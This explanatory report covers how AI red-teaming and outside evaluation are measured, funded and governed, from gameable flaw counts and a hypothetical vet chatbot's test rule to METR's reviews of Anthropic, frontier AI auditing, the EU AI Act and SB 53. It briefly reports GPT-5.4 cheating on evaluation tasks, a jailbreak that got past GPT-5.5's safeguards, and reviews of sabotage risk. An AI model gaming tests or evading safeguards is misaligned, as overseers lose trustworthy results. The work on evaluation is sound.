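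The units that rated their managers more highly had more detected errors. Detected errors had a correlation of 0.74 with the nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with how well staff thought their unit performed, where 1 would mean that two rankings matched exactly. Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on people's willingness to report errors as well as on how many they make.

The correlation between errors and coaching differed by how investigators learned of the errors, which supports this reading. It was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. Another researcher, who had not seen the error figures or the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit.

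The study covered only eight units, and Edmondson acknowledged that it could not separate errors made from errors detected. The survey's direct measure of willingness to report correlated at 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't prove that the open units were safer, but it does show that a manager who rewarded the unit with the fewest reported errors might have rewarded the one with the most frightened staff.

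Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) contrasts punitive and open hospital units. Managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake compared the experience to being treated as a naughty toddler. In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own errors. Edmondson told the magazine that this was a feature of small groups, typically four to 20 people, not of a hospital's whole culture. That is more encouraging than the Defense Science Board's view, because it suggests that one good manager can make a team candid inside a company that isn't.

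The comparison with nurses fits best where an AI company relies on engineers and support staff to report failures they have noticed or caused. It fits red teams less well, because their job is to report other people's mistakes, while the nurses were reporting their own or those of close colleagues.

Counting reported flaws can make the worse of two chatbots look better, as when testers report 15 of one chatbot's 20 flaws but only 10 of another's 40. Setting a target for the count, whether high or low, makes it more misleading. Testers who earn a bonus for many findings can split one flaw into five, and a manager who earns one for few findings can ask for a gentler test.

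### Measures that are harder to game

Time to repair is a better measure, provided that it runs from the first report to a successful retest and is reported alongside findings that nobody has repaired. If a team fixes six of ten findings in five days each and leaves the other four open for 200 days, the average time to repair of the repaired findings is five days. Reporting the share repaired by the deadline (60 per cent) and the age of the oldest open finding (200 days) is more accurate.

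A team can check whether its repairs fixed the underlying problems by measuring the share that survive a retest, as long as the retest includes prompts that the engineers haven't seen. Suppose 18 of 20 repairs hold up against the original prompts but only 12 hold up against new ones. The survival rate is then 60 per cent, and six of the repairs probably blocked only the wording of the original prompts.

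A company can estimate how many flaws its red-teaming has missed by having two teams test the same version separately. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10 and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30. The teams have found 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, and an overlap of only four makes the estimate very rough. But the estimate is hard to manipulate unless the teams share their findings.

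The Air Force's red team counted itself successful when its data had changed a development plan or a purchase. This measure has a weakness as a target, because a sound system may need no changes and a team under pressure can always recommend a trivial one. It works better in a yearly review, where 20 exercises in a row that changed nothing would be a reason to ask whether the systems were really that good or the testing was too weak.

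### A one-page rule for a small company

A hypothetical company of twelve people runs appointment bookings for vets. Its one chatbot answers pet owners' questions and moves their appointments, using a model rented from a large developer. Together, the staff work about 2,640 days a year. An exercise as large as Ofcom's hypothetical 143 person-days would take more than 5 per cent of that, so they write a one-page rule.

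- The chatbot must never reveal one customer's details to another, change a booking for someone who hasn't logged in, or recommend a dose of medicine.
- Before any change goes live, including an edit to the chatbot's instructions, software runs 300 saved prompts on the complete chatbot.
- After a new model, a new tool or a new type of customer, two people who didn't build the change attack the chatbot for a day each. They also do this if six months pass without such a change.
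- One forbidden reply stops the release. Nobody repeats a failed test until someone has made a repair.
- The head of customer support can stop a release. The founder can overrule this only by writing the reasons under the finding, and that decision expires after three months.
- Each finding has a named owner. If the live chatbot gives a forbidden reply, the owner switches off the affected feature the same day and repairs it within five working days. Other repairs may take 30 days.
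- A finding closes when someone other than the repairer has tried 20 new variations without success.
- The company keeps 15 engineer-days a year for repairs, and nobody may use them for new features.
- We have not tested other languages, long conversations or attacks by experts.

Five human exercises a year take ten days of testing. Writing the saved prompts takes about four days, checking alarms five and retesting two. With 15 days for repairs, the total is 36 days, or 1.4 per cent of the company's working time.

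The company can't afford specialist attackers, and 300 prompts will often miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts. It can't look inside the rented model, so it has to trust the developer's system card on dangers such as hacking skills. Its red team can't be truly independent, because everyone works for the founder. The rule makes overruling the head of support more awkward, but it can't protect that person's job.

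System design can partly make up for limited testing time. If a booking system gives its chatbot only the logged-in customer's records, no prompt can extract anyone else's, and testers with two days can spend them on other things.

Suppose the developer then replaces the rented model, and four of the 300 saved prompts now get the chatbot to recommend a dose. The founder has promised to show the new version at a trade fair on Friday. The head of support stops the release, and an engineer makes the chatbot reply with the vet's phone number whenever a message names a medicine. All the saved prompts then pass, but when a colleague tries new variations and asks how many of "the little white pills" to give a spaniel, the chatbot suggests two. With a day left, the founder agrees to switch off the question-answering and show only the bookings.

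## Outside testers, disclosure duties and legal protection

At the vets' booking company, the head of support can stop a release but still depends on the founder for a job. If a university group tested the same chatbot, the founder couldn't dismiss its members or cut their pay, and they could tell vets across the country that the chatbot recommends doses for spaniels. Outside testers can therefore counter the fear of bad findings in a way that no internal reporting line can. They can also run the same test at several companies, which shows whether one company's result is unusual.

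Outside testers can't order a repair, and Casper and colleagues found a specific public response to only a small share of serious outside findings. Outsiders also know less about the system than its builders and usually arrive later. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments complement internal safety work but don't replace it. That view suits developers, but it is right that outside assessments can't replace internal work, because a group that visits twice a year can't check every edit to a chatbot's instructions.

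### Four questions about independence

An outside tester can still depend on the company in ways that shape the result. Most of these ties concern who pays, who chooses the questions, who controls access, and who may publish.

Suppose the furniture shop hires a consultancy to test its chatbot. The shop pays the fee and decides whether to hire the consultancy again. It asks only whether the chatbot is rude, and it provides a test copy with no customer records, so no address can leak during the test. The contract also lets the shop block the report. Even if the consultants were skilled and honest, customers would learn nothing about the address leak.

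A university group that opens ordinary customer accounts and pays for its own work does much better on three of the questions. But it sees only a chat window, and the shop can close the group's accounts. The group might prove that the chatbot leaks addresses but be unable to find out why, or whether anyone has exploited the leak. Testers often have to give up some independence from a company to learn more about its system.

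The page for METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on AI models, going back to GPT-4 in 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three had no company involvement and cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone could download. METR could study those models closely without anyone's permission, but its work on the leading closed models depended on companies that could have refused.

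### Who tests and who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, maps every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal, leaving about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per system card. Several developers cited the same few outside evaluators, and developers funded some of the evaluators they cited.

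Most of the rest of the money came from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was more concentrated than chance would produce. Even if no funder ever interferes, when a handful of funders share a view of which dangers matter, most evaluators may end up studying those dangers and neglecting others.

The 68 per cent is a share of the number of evaluations, so an afternoon's test and a month's investigation count equally. It also covers only what developers chose to put in their system cards and what evaluators and funders disclosed. A high internal share isn't a fault in itself, since OpenAI's own tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It is more worrying that outside evaluations usually come from the same few organisations, which sometimes have a financial tie to the developer.

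### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Financial auditors see a company's private accounts and publish a conclusion that investors can rely on. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for the most capable AI developers. Auditors would have deep but secure access to non-public information, which they would use to check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions.

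The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Recommended use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
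| AAL-3 | A fuller check of systems and processes, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 is the best of current practice, so even a good audit today can't rule out that a company has hidden something important. A finding of "no serious problem" would be much stronger evidence at AAL-4 than at AAL-1, and printing the level beside the conclusion would help readers tell the difference.

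Several parts of the proposal address the failures that make red teaming superficial. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait out a cooling-off period before moving to or from a developer, to protect their independence. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they no longer apply, so that people do not rely on old results. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the non-profit body that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

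Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI companies and would gain work and influence from more auditing. The proposal may still be right, but their interest in it is a reason to ask for evidence that audits change what companies do.

### What industry guidance covers

The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions of outside assessment. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own tests, for example by rerunning them or asking whether the results support the conclusion. In robustness work, they test the system with their own methods. In supplementation, they provide the developer with extra expertise or staff.

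Each function catches different mistakes. If the furniture shop's engineers miscounted the successful attacks, rerunning the tests would reveal it. A review of the test plan might show that nobody had thought of quoting a wrong address. A reviewer of the final argument could object that 500 failed attacks don't prove the chatbot is safe. But an outside specialist who spends a week running the shop's own prompts adds to its staff and provides hardly any independent check. A company that says only that "external experts took part" could mean any of these roles.

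Under the forum's guidance, developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Developers judge this themselves, so they largely control access and the choice of questions. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is more useful on reporting results. In it, OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether a test measures what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold up, or how it compares with other models. Evaluators should also describe the attempts, time and money they used, and the "harness", the software that gives a model tools and memory during a test.

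These details can change the result a lot. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Readers can also spot an under-resourced test if they know its budget. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that result was a lower bound.

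The playbook does not cover who pays evaluators or who may publish their results. It also includes a small example of how a developer can influence what is tested. The institute's experts found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test, but OpenAI had supplied the requests. The experts could choose how to attack. If they had failed, readers would have wanted to know whether other requests would have been harder to block.

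### METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports during 2026, under terms that varied between reviews. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It assessed the 11 February version and a later one received on 3 March, and promised to publish again if the public text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Such a promise stops a company from getting approval for one document and publishing a different one.

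In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR's willingness to publish this criticism shows that its review was more than a formality. But its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also states that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, and that METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

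The next review gave Anthropic more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The veto still matters, because readers would never have seen the review if Anthropic had used it. Readers can take the veto into account only because METR published the terms.

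In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It also said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

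METR's largest investigation of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR staff reviewed computing power, staffing data, employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it relied on records and on what Anthropic staff told it. Higher assurance levels are meant to reduce this kind of reliance. METR had previously worked in a similar way with OpenAI, whose answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results of its GPT-5 tests, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

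#### The August risk report

The access allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public August report with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa writes, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

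According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". This resembles how the furniture shop's address leak became "minor privacy issues" on a slide. It doesn't establish suppression, which must be deliberate, and Anthropic itself had given METR the document that revealed the difference. But the public would not have known about the difference if an outsider had not seen both versions.

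#### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but the terms allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on anything redacted. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's statement that it saw nothing likely to stop progress from accelerating further.

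This matters more because the public evidence fits such different answers. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and is 1.4 if they include other companies' models. METR relied partly on the hidden evidence to settle on two, and acknowledged that readers had to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

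Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help its rivals move faster. This is a serious concern, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could worsen the danger METR was investigating. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't separate the two motives. One answer is to show the full report to someone who must keep it confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest boards and, in some cases, regulators, while Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the report.

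The four questions show how METR's terms differed between October and November, and how both compare with the auditing proposal.

| Question | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November | Auditing proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee | Undecided, but auditors disclose financial ties |
| Who chooses the questions? | METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's report | METR controlled its methods and conclusions | Auditors define their criteria |
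| Who controls access? | Anthropic, which supplied its internal report | Anthropic, which could decline requests | Standards would match access to the audit's scope |
| Who may publish? | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto | METR, subject to redaction of private information | Auditors and companies may redact the public version |

METR refuses fees but still has some financial ties to AI companies. It acknowledges that they have given it free access and tokens, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. It would also lose its most valuable source of information if a company stopped cooperating.

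### Duties in force in December 2026

Companies entered all these arrangements voluntarily and could end them. Laws can make some of them compulsory, but the main legal duties cover only developers of very capable models.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" under the Act must evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, demand access to it, restrict it, and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives developers that fear bad findings a reason to test, because they can now be fined for not testing even if no flaw becomes public.

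The Act doesn't state how much testing is enough. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific, but signing it is voluntary, and developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Besides the 20 business days for most evaluations, signatories promise testers enough computing power to rerun tests and enough engineers to find errors in the results. They also promise to use qualified independent evaluators. The main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception is reasonable while so few evaluators exist, but a developer could use it as an excuse after offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

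The code also addresses reliance on old results. Signatories must update the report they send to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to think its case for safety no longer holds. They must update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed. The AI Office sees the full reports, but the public may get only a summary.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly about disclosure. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, including during the weeks or months before a public launch. A company can redact trade secrets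 and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of this size.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire outside testers. A company that used none can meet its duty to report on outside testing by writing "no third party assessed this model", but it may prefer not to publish that, particularly when competitors can name an evaluator.

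#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 also protects some employees who report danger. A developer can't punish staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety incidents for reporting company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or break this law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on their report. This could help a tester whose finding never reaches the board.

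SB 53's protection is narrow. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in one incident, so a leak of home addresses wouldn't qualify. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and colleagues with the power to act, but not to outside evaluators. That omission matters because one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed said the company had objected to his communications with METR, an outside evaluator. The law also doesn't cover people who never worked for the developer, such as academic testers.

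European protection is broader in some ways. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. Whistleblowers can go to the authorities directly, but the directive protects public disclosure only under stricter conditions, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

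#### Safe harbours for researchers

Outside testers face other risks. Someone who tricks the furniture shop's chatbot into revealing a made-up customer's address may be breaking the shop's terms of use, and perhaps a computer-crime law. The shop might sue or close the tester's account. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects researchers from these consequences if they act in good faith and follow certain rules.

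Signatories to the EU's code already promise a limited safe harbour to independent evaluators whom they give access. They agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, as long as the evaluators don't disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. Signatories can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, which gives them time to fix problems without letting them block publication indefinitely.

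Brundage and colleagues call on policymakers and developers to create safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practice and the protection doesn't create a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. A safe harbour would encourage researchers to report flaws, but it wouldn't give them any more access.

These rules bear on different failures.

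| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act duty to test | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Fear of discovery | How thorough the tests must be |
| Code of practice on time, staff and computing power | Voluntary | Under-resourcing | Developers that haven't signed |
| Code of practice on updated reports | Voluntary | Reliance on point-in-time tests | Changes between updates |
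| SB 53 disclosure duties | Binding | Suppression | Whether outsiders test at all |
| SB 53 whistleblower protection | Binding | Suppression | Lesser harms and most other staff |
| EU whistleblower protection | Binding | Suppression | Most direct disclosure to the public |
| General safe harbour for researchers | Proposed | Suppression of outside findings | Access to the system |

None of them helps the furniture shop much, because it rents its model and puts no lives at risk. Its customers rely on ordinary data-protection and consumer law, and on its managers' decisions.

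### Objections to stronger rules

Rules can turn testing into minimum compliance. The Chinese engineer whose company aimed to be the "second least" compliant described this, and Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. A developer could give testers 20 business days but leave them with broken accounts for 15. Minimum requirements still help when companies would otherwise offer less, as with testers who got three days. Regulators can reduce the danger by letting evaluators choose the methods and keep some of the tests secret, because a list of sensitive words is much easier to satisfy than an expert who is free to try anything. They can also ask what a developer changed as a result of the testing.

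Mandatory disclosure might also discourage companies from testing. In the earlier cost model, not testing cost the company 2 units on average, while an early test and repair cost 1.2. If the law makes the company publish every serious finding, and the embarrassment costs 5 units, testing costs 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 5) = 2.2 units on average, and the company is better off not testing. The best remedy is to require companies to disclose missing tests too. If admitting that it had not tested cost the company 1 unit in lost sales, not testing would cost 3 units and testing would again be cheaper. A duty to test, like the one in the AI Act, has the same effect.

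Public candour also doesn't always hurt companies as much as they fear. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's August report contained alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose, and thought somewhat better of the company after reading it. But this is the reaction of one sympathetic reader, who had to presume that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst. Customers or a court might react differently.

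A third worry is that evaluators will soften their reports to please whoever pays them. Disclosing the payment helps readers to discount a report but doesn't make it more honest. It would be better for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator and pay it from a fund to which all developers contribute. Even then, an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to be gentle, so a legal right of access may matter as much as the source of the money. Cotra, who works at METR, also suggests that evaluators publish as much of their evidence and method as they can, so that other scientists can see which of them are competent and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Heavy redaction weakens this scrutiny, as the November assessment showed.

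Recent incidents support the objection about security. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models, and in May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its security spending. Every extra organisation with access adds some risk. If five evaluators each had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10 per cent.

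Developers can lower that risk by keeping the most sensitive material on their own premises and showing it only to a few evaluators under strict confidentiality. They can also give evaluators only the access their question requires. Someone checking a model for a hidden backdoor may need its weights. METR, however, studied the speed of Anthropic's research from records and interviews, so no one could have stolen an unreleased Claude model by breaking into METR afterwards.
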